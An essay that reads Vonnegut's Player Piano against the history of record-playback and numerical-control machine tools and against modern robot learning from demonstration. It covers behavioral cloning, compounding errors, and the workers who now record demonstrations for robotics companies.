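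A real factory might not have used tape for such a long run. B. Kuttner, who ran a company called Computer Tool and Die Systems, wrote to The New York Review of Books in December 1984 that programmable machines were most economical for batches of about 50 to 2,000 parts, and that larger runs justified a special machine built for that part alone. Vonnegut partly accounts for this by making the lathes old machines that were converted in wartime. That does not explain the rest of the novel's economy, which makes refrigerators, cars and much else. Their designs presumably change, and Vonnegut does not say who cuts the first part for a new design.

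Noble calls his picture of machinists running automated production speculation, but a little evidence supports it. Erik Christensen, a technical consultant to Britain's Trades Union Congress, studied automatic machine tools there in 1968 and found only six jig borers, which drill holes at very precise positions, that used record-playback. The machinists who ran them had kept control of the work and the same pay scale as on ordinary machines. Christensen doubted that this would last, because most firms wanted to move decisions into the planning department. He found the same result on lathes that machinists set up by plugging connections into a board. That method involves no recording, so keeping the programming on the shop floor was probably what protected the men.

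Even on Noble's account, recording would have saved the jobs of only the few machinists whose skill it multiplied, and most of the men in Vonnegut's saloon would still have lost theirs.

### Did control decide it?

The best evidence for Noble's argument comes from Ford. In the late 1960s Ralph Kuhn, a supervisor in the company's tool and die shop in Dearborn, taught two machinists in a few hours to prepare numerical control tapes with a calculator and five or six basic commands. For three typical parts, their tapes cost a fifth as much as those from the programming office and took a quarter of the time. The shop used Kuhn's method for a year and a half. As contract negotiations approached, the United Auto Workers insisted that workers keep the programming, and Ford ordered Kuhn to return to the office method. Kuhn later asked why it mattered who controlled the programming if it was cheaper.

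If Kuhn's account is accurate, Ford paid extra to keep machinists from programming. The machinists in that account were writing good numerical control programs rather than making recordings, so the technology did not require Ford to put programming in an office.

Kuttner made a similar point about small shops in The New York Review of Books. He had never seen the change to numerical control succeed without an experienced machinist in charge of it, and he thought that planning the cuts as well as making them was "the opposite of deskilling". He also claimed that about 90 percent of the machines were in job shops, nearly all of them small firms. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book for the magazine, disputed this, citing a 1983 survey that found 60 percent of them in plants with more than a hundred employees. Fallows still found Noble's book a mixture of "the masterful and the overstated",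 and was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably oppresses workers.

Hamilton accuses Noble of bias towards proving that managers' desire for control explains the technology, and of relying largely on interviews with shop-floor workers. The second charge is wrong about record-playback, because Noble's witnesses there are mostly engineers and managers, several of whom said that control was the issue. Hamilton also objects that recording one machinist multiplies that machinist's mistakes. It does, but programmed machines also repeat a programmer's mistakes, and General Electric planned to erase errors from its tapes. His better argument is that the shapes of parts such as turbine blades increasingly came from mathematical theory, so it made sense to program the machine directly from the figures instead of having someone cut a perfect part first.

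The slow sales of numerical control are a bigger problem for the argument. No aerospace company would risk its own money on the MIT system between 1952 and 1955. The Air Force created the market by buying 105 machines for its contractors, and Hamilton finds that four British projects of the same period failed to attract the customers they expected. If managers had wanted control over machinists badly enough to decide which technology they chose, they should have been quicker to pay for numerical control. Noble's own case histories also contain more ordinary causes. The Gisholt company developed its own recording lathe, but the inventor died, the machine tool trade slumped, and Giddings and Lewis bought the firm.

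Control over workers was therefore a motive, and at Ford perhaps the decisive one, but Air Force money and the demands of making aircraft parts better explain the original choice. Neither explains why so few ordinary shops got record-playback as a cheaper alternative. This puzzled Frederick Cunningham, a pioneer of numerical control, who remarked in 1954 that the recording machines "look pretty practical".

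### What happened to machinists

Numerical control affected skill less than either side's rhetoric suggested. Keefe (1991), in *Numerically Controlled Machine Tools and Worker Skills*, traced 57 machining jobs in the American machinery industry and found that thirty years of the technology had lowered average skill by about 1 percent or had no significant effect on it, depending on the measure. But an average can hide differences between jobs, and case studies by the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) found that running a numerically controlled machine was less challenging than running a conventional one.

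The effect on employment came late. The Wilson Quarterly's *Technology's Revenge* observes that for twenty years after *Player Piano*, rich countries created the kind of well-paid work for people of average skill that Vonnegut expected machines to destroy. The early MIT machines were too expensive for most manufacturers, but from the 1970s cheaper Japanese machines and then microprocessors spread the technology. In *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022) compared industries by how much the types of machine tools they used became computerized between 1970 and 2010. Industries with a greater shift to computerized tools raised output per worker and cut production jobs. Union members largely escaped the losses, and many of the displaced workers found jobs outside metalworking.

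The trade still exists. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Machinists and Tool and Die Makers*, updated on October 29, 2026, lists about 288,300 machinists' jobs in the United States in 2025 and projects 291,200 in 2035, an increase of 1 percent, compared with 3 percent for all occupations. It projects that jobs for tool and die makers, who make the tools and molds that shape other parts, will fall 9 percent from 56,700. The median machinist earned $58,750 in 2025, about 15 percent more than the median for all workers.

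Many of them do a version of the work that Ford took away from Kuhn's machinists. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, machinists enter the instructions that set the cutting path, the speed and the rate at which the tool advances. But the division that Noble described remains. The bureau lists the specialist programmers who turn designs into cutting instructions as a separate occupation.

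## Rudy Hertz read as a teacher of robots

Record-playback found few buyers in machine shops, but it became the usual way to program the first industrial robots. George Devol, a self-taught inventor from Kentucky, built a recording control for a lathe soon after the war. By his own account, he made a part while recording the lathe's actions magnetically, and the lathe could then make identical parts unattended. He called this a "teachable machine" and said that MIT's engineers were programming their machine, "not teaching it".

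Devol received a patent on a magnetic memory for such machines in 1954 but failed to interest IBM in it. Two years later he began working with Joseph Engelberger, an aerospace engineer, whose new company, Unimation, turned the idea into a robot arm called the Unimate. Unimation built the first one in 1958. The Henry Ford's *The 3 Minute Memory Course, Unimation Inc., 1971*, a museum page about one of the company's brochures, dates the first installation, in a General Motors plant, to 1961.

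To program a Unimate, a worker guided its arm by hand through a job such as spot welding or spray painting, and the robot recorded the motions and repeated them. Engelberger looked into numerical control in 1959 but found it too expensive and too difficult, since the motions of an arm that reaches freely around a workpiece are much harder to describe in numbers than those of a cutter on a few fixed axes. He had his sales staff teach factory workers to program the robots and urged engineers to keep away because he feared they would make the robots more sophisticated and less practical. Managers complained that workers would dawdle while recording, much as General Electric's customers had complained about machinists, but Unimation kept the method.

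A painter who led a Unimate robot through his strokes had more in common with Rudy than anyone known to have worked on General Electric's recordings, because the engineers there did their own machining. But the robot still repeated one path, so if a car door hung an inch too low, it sprayed the place where the door should have been.

### Murphy's reading

Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, wrote about *Player Piano* in the journal *Science Robotics* in February 2023. In an NPR radio interview that week, *The parallels between Vonnegut's science fiction and our modern-day world*, Murphy said that Rudy lost his job because "they had a robot learn by demonstration". By Murphy's account, Rudy showed the robot how he worked, and the engineers recorded his motions, learned from them and no longer needed him. *The novel, Player Piano, started the familiar discordant tune*, a post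 on Murphy's website Robotics Through Science Fiction, lists learning by demonstration among the technologies that Vonnegut predicted correctly, along with a checkers-playing machine and automated medical diagnosis.

Several details of this reading do not match the novel. Rudy never shows a robot anything, and no machine in Building 58 learns. The fifty lathes could not make even a slightly longer shaft without a new recording. The lost job does not fit well either, because Rudy was about ready to retire.

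Murphy also told NPR that Rudy was proud but "very distraught". In the novel, he is proud but shows no distress. Even when Rudy tells Paul how little he has left, he is boasting. The unhappy people in the saloon are Paul and the younger men. Murphy's term "universal basic income" is also slightly inaccurate, because the Army and the Reeks and Wrecks are closer to compulsory public employment.

Mary Louise Kelly, the interviewer, added that Rudy had trained the robot to do his work "but even better". The novel partly supports this, since Paul thinks that even the worn-out lathes waste far less than the plant did under human control. But Paul is comparing a recording of the best man in the shop with everyone who used to work there, including workers with hangovers, and nobody in the novel compares the tape with Rudy himself.

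Murphy can reasonably be defended, because Devol and the robot industry after him used "teach" for plain recording and replay. In that older sense, Rudy taught the lathes. Murphy's post also prefaces its summary of the novel's theme with "Robotics veracity aside", which Kelly left out when quoting it on air. But by learning from demonstration, roboticists now usually mean something other than recording and replay, and Vonnegut did not describe that.

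### A bar that sits out of place

A playback machine stores positions against time. Four seconds into the job, it puts the tool where the tool was four seconds into the recording. Learning from demonstration starts from pairs. Each pair consists of an observation, meaning what the robot's cameras and other sensors showed at some moment, and the action the person took at that moment. A computer then fits a policy to the pairs, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns any observation into an action. In the simplest version, known as behavioral cloning, the computer adjusts the policy π to make this average as small as possible:

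(1/N) × Σ ‖π(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

Here N is the number of pairs, oᵢ is an observation, aᵢ is what the person did, and π(oᵢ) is what the policy would have done. The formula squares the gap between the two actions and averages the result over all pairs.

Suppose a machinist has to start a cut one inch from the end of a bar. When he makes the recording, the end of the bar sits at the lathe's zero point, so he starts the cut at 1.000 inch. The next bar slips, and its end sits at 0.010 inch. The tape still starts the cut at 1.000 inch, now only 0.990 inch from the end. This mistake is ten times the error of General Electric's lathe, and the control circuit would not react to it, just as it would not react to a worn tool.

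Now suppose the machinist demonstrates the cut on three bars while a camera measures where each one sits. Their ends are at 0, 0.020 and 0.040 inch, and he starts his cuts at 1.000, 1.020 and 1.040. A simple rule fits all three without error:

start of cut = 1.000 + position of the bar's end

For the bar at 0.010 inch, which he never demonstrated, the rule gives 1.010, and the cut starts in the right place.

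The rule works because the three bars sat in different places. If all three had sat at zero, "always start at 1.000" would have fitted the demonstrations equally well, and the trained policy might have been no better than the tape. The camera can also introduce errors. If it misreads the bar's position by five thousandths, the cut will be off by five thousandths, whereas a tape would avoid that error if the bar was properly seated. The lathes in Building 58 clamp each bar between two supports before cutting, which holds it in nearly the same place every time. For a long run of one shaft, that clamp and a tape are probably better than a camera and a neural network.

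Even a robot that learns can end up with little more than a recording. In NHPR's *'Self-aware' robots can learn complex tasks by watching humans* (2026), a researcher named Gupta gives the example of a robot that has learned a tennis backhand. It can hit the same ball perfectly again and again, but the stroke fails if the opponent moves or the light changes.

### How small errors grow

A skilled person rarely gets into trouble during a demonstration, so the data used to train a learned policy contain few examples of recovering from mistakes. When the robot makes a small mistake, it ends up in a situation the demonstrations did not cover, where its next action is more likely to be wrong as well. General Electric's recording lathe could not drift like this, because its circuit kept pulling the tool back to the recorded path.

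Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a limit on the damage in 2010. Suppose a task has T steps, and at each step the policy has a probability of at most ε of making its first mistake. In the worst case the robot never recovers. A mistake on the first step then spoils all T steps, a mistake on the second spoils T − 1, and so on, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most:

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1) ÷ 2

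The average number of spoiled steps grows roughly with the square of T. If ε is one in a thousand, a task of 100 steps has about 5 spoiled steps on average, and a task of 200 steps has about 20. Many real tasks have fewer, because a robot can often recover from a mistake. For example, a robot that brushes against a mug can often still pick it up.

Ross and Bagnell published a remedy with Geoffrey Gordon in 2011. They let the robot act on its own policy, ask a person what it should have done in each situation, add those answers to the data and train again. After several rounds, the data include the robot's typical mistakes and how to recover from them. If the robot can always recover within five steps, the expected damage is at most 5 × ε × T, or half a step for the shorter task and one step for the longer, so doubling the task's length now only doubles the damage. The method needs the teacher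 to stay after the first demonstration, whereas Rudy's part ended once his movements were recorded.

### What robots have learned from people

Demonstrations can save a lot of trial and error. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. When they rewarded the robot only for success, it never learned. When they also rewarded it for steps along the way, such as touching the hammer, it learned after 50 hours of training but held the hammer awkwardly. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and had better technique.

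Qian, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *PianoMime*, trained simulated robot hands to play the piano using YouTube videos of professional pianists. They extracted the fingertip movements from the videos, trained the hands to play each song, and then combined the results into one policy meant to play any song. In one design they tried, the first part of the policy determines where the fingertips should go, and the second calculates how the joints must move to get them there. The 2024 preprint of *PianoMime* reports an F1 score of about 56 percent on songs outside the training set. F1 penalizes both missed keys and wrong ones, so if a song called for 100 key presses and the hands made 100, a score of 56 percent would mean that 56 were right. The player piano in Vonnegut's saloon is much more accurate, but it can play only the songs on its rolls.

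Companies are now working on a larger scale. *Tutor Intelligence builds Data Factory to train robot AI* (Demaitre, 2026) describes 100 two-armed robots in an old mill in Watertown, Massachusetts. Between 45 and 50 people in Mexico and the Philippines operate them remotely, with help from staff on site. They started with jobs such as picking up sponges and bags of snacks. Tutor Intelligence runs the same policy on all the robots at once, so a rare fault that might take eight hours to appear on one robot appears in about five minutes.

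Demaitre reports no success rate for these robots, but gives results for the company's older one-armed model, which packs and stacks boxes. Paul Baker, the chief financial officer of a firm that uses it, reports 99.9 percent quality and says that programming a new product now takes one day instead of five. These figures come from a satisfied customer, not a controlled test. They suggest that a new product still takes some teaching, as a new part did with record-playback.

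Engineers can teach robots some skills without recording anyone. According to Understanding AI, practically every company that makes humanoid robots teaches them to walk by trial and error in a simulator. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI took a similar approach to handling objects, generating 5,704 hours of simulated practice in 94,200 settings. A real robot trained this way could put an apple on a plate. The researchers did not attempt cloth, food or fitting a peg into a hole, because simulators were not accurate enough. Like these tasks, cutting metal depends on contact and friction, so engineers would probably still need to record somebody like Rudy to train a robot machinist.

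### The people companies now record

Some people supply demonstrations from home. Kim (2026), in *The Gig Workers who are Training Humanoid Robots at Home*, describes Zeus, a medical student in Nigeria, who comes back from the hospital, straps an iPhone to his forehead and films himself putting a sheet on his bed, moving slowly to keep his hands in the picture. *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026) covers similar work in homes, factories and studios, with head cameras, video glasses and motion sensors. Sriramyachandra, who sends recordings to the data company Objectways, says her equipment "blares 'hands not detected'" when she gets it wrong. Rudy was recorded making his usual kind of part on a lathe, but these workers have to adapt their movements to the camera.

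Others operate robots directly, because video does not show how hard a hand is gripping. The Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* follows Fernando Flores, a "senior robotic pilot" at Encord, a San Francisco company. Flores can spend eight hours a day making a pair of robot arms pour the same cup of coffee, emptying the mug back into the pot by hand each time. He moves the mug or changes what is on the counter, which gives the policy varied examples, as the three bars did in the lathe example. He says "there actually is critical thinking" in the work.

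These workers understand what they are doing better than Rudy did. Flores knows that he is training robots, and one woman interviewed in *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* says she may get a robot herself one day. Someone who films housework for an app can stop, but a factory worker has a harder time refusing a camera that his employer wants him to wear. The workers may also not know who will use the recordings, since Encord says it cannot name most of its clients.

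Rudy got a beer and some time off for being recorded, while today's trainers do it as a job. The Miami Herald reports that Encord charges its clients up to $1,000 an hour for training data, but not how much of that Flores earns. Encord plans to open a center in Hayward, California, where people will take control of robots that get stuck, and later to move such work to cheaper places abroad or in the Midwest. A San Francisco company called Gatsby has already had an operator in Mexico clean an American home by controlling a robot remotely.

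Most of these people are not recording their own trade. Zeus is training to be a doctor, and Flores is not a barista. The closest parallel to Rudy is a group of cleaners in New York. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, a startup called Shift offered on May 28, 2026, to clean any apartment in the city for free. It sent cleaners with cameras under the brims of their caps and planned to sell the recordings to robotics companies. According to the newsletter, the offer was probably partly a gimmick, but the cleaners did real cleaning while the cameras ran.

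Teaching robots also takes far more recording than it did in the novel, where three engineers recorded one machinist in one afternoon. The largest open collection of robot demonstrations holds 3,500 hours, about a year and three quarters of full-time work for one person, and roboticists consider it far too small. China has more than 40 state-owned centers where people demonstrate movements to robots. Josh Gruenstein, who runs Tutor Intelligence, talks of "a mass transfer of intelligence from 8 billion humans".

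Rudy's foreman meant the company to copy its best worker, but companies now use so many demonstrators that they no longer do this. Tutor Intelligence adjusts its recordings so that fast and slow operators appear to work at similar speeds. The formula for behavioral cloning also favors the average. If half the demonstrators steer a tool one inch to the left of a clamp and half steer it one inch to the right, the action with the smallest squared error is straight ahead, into the clamp. Newer policies avoid this by learning a range of possible actions and choosing one.

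Companies can raise the average by throwing away bad attempts. Flores deletes the record when he spills coffee, just as General Electric's engineers planned to erase a machinist's mistakes from the tape. This makes good sense for a tape, but it can deprive a policy of useful examples, because an attempt that goes wrong may also show how a person recovers. Encord seems to keep some of the smaller slips, since Flores says that data become useless after more than three mistakes in a row within 15 seconds.
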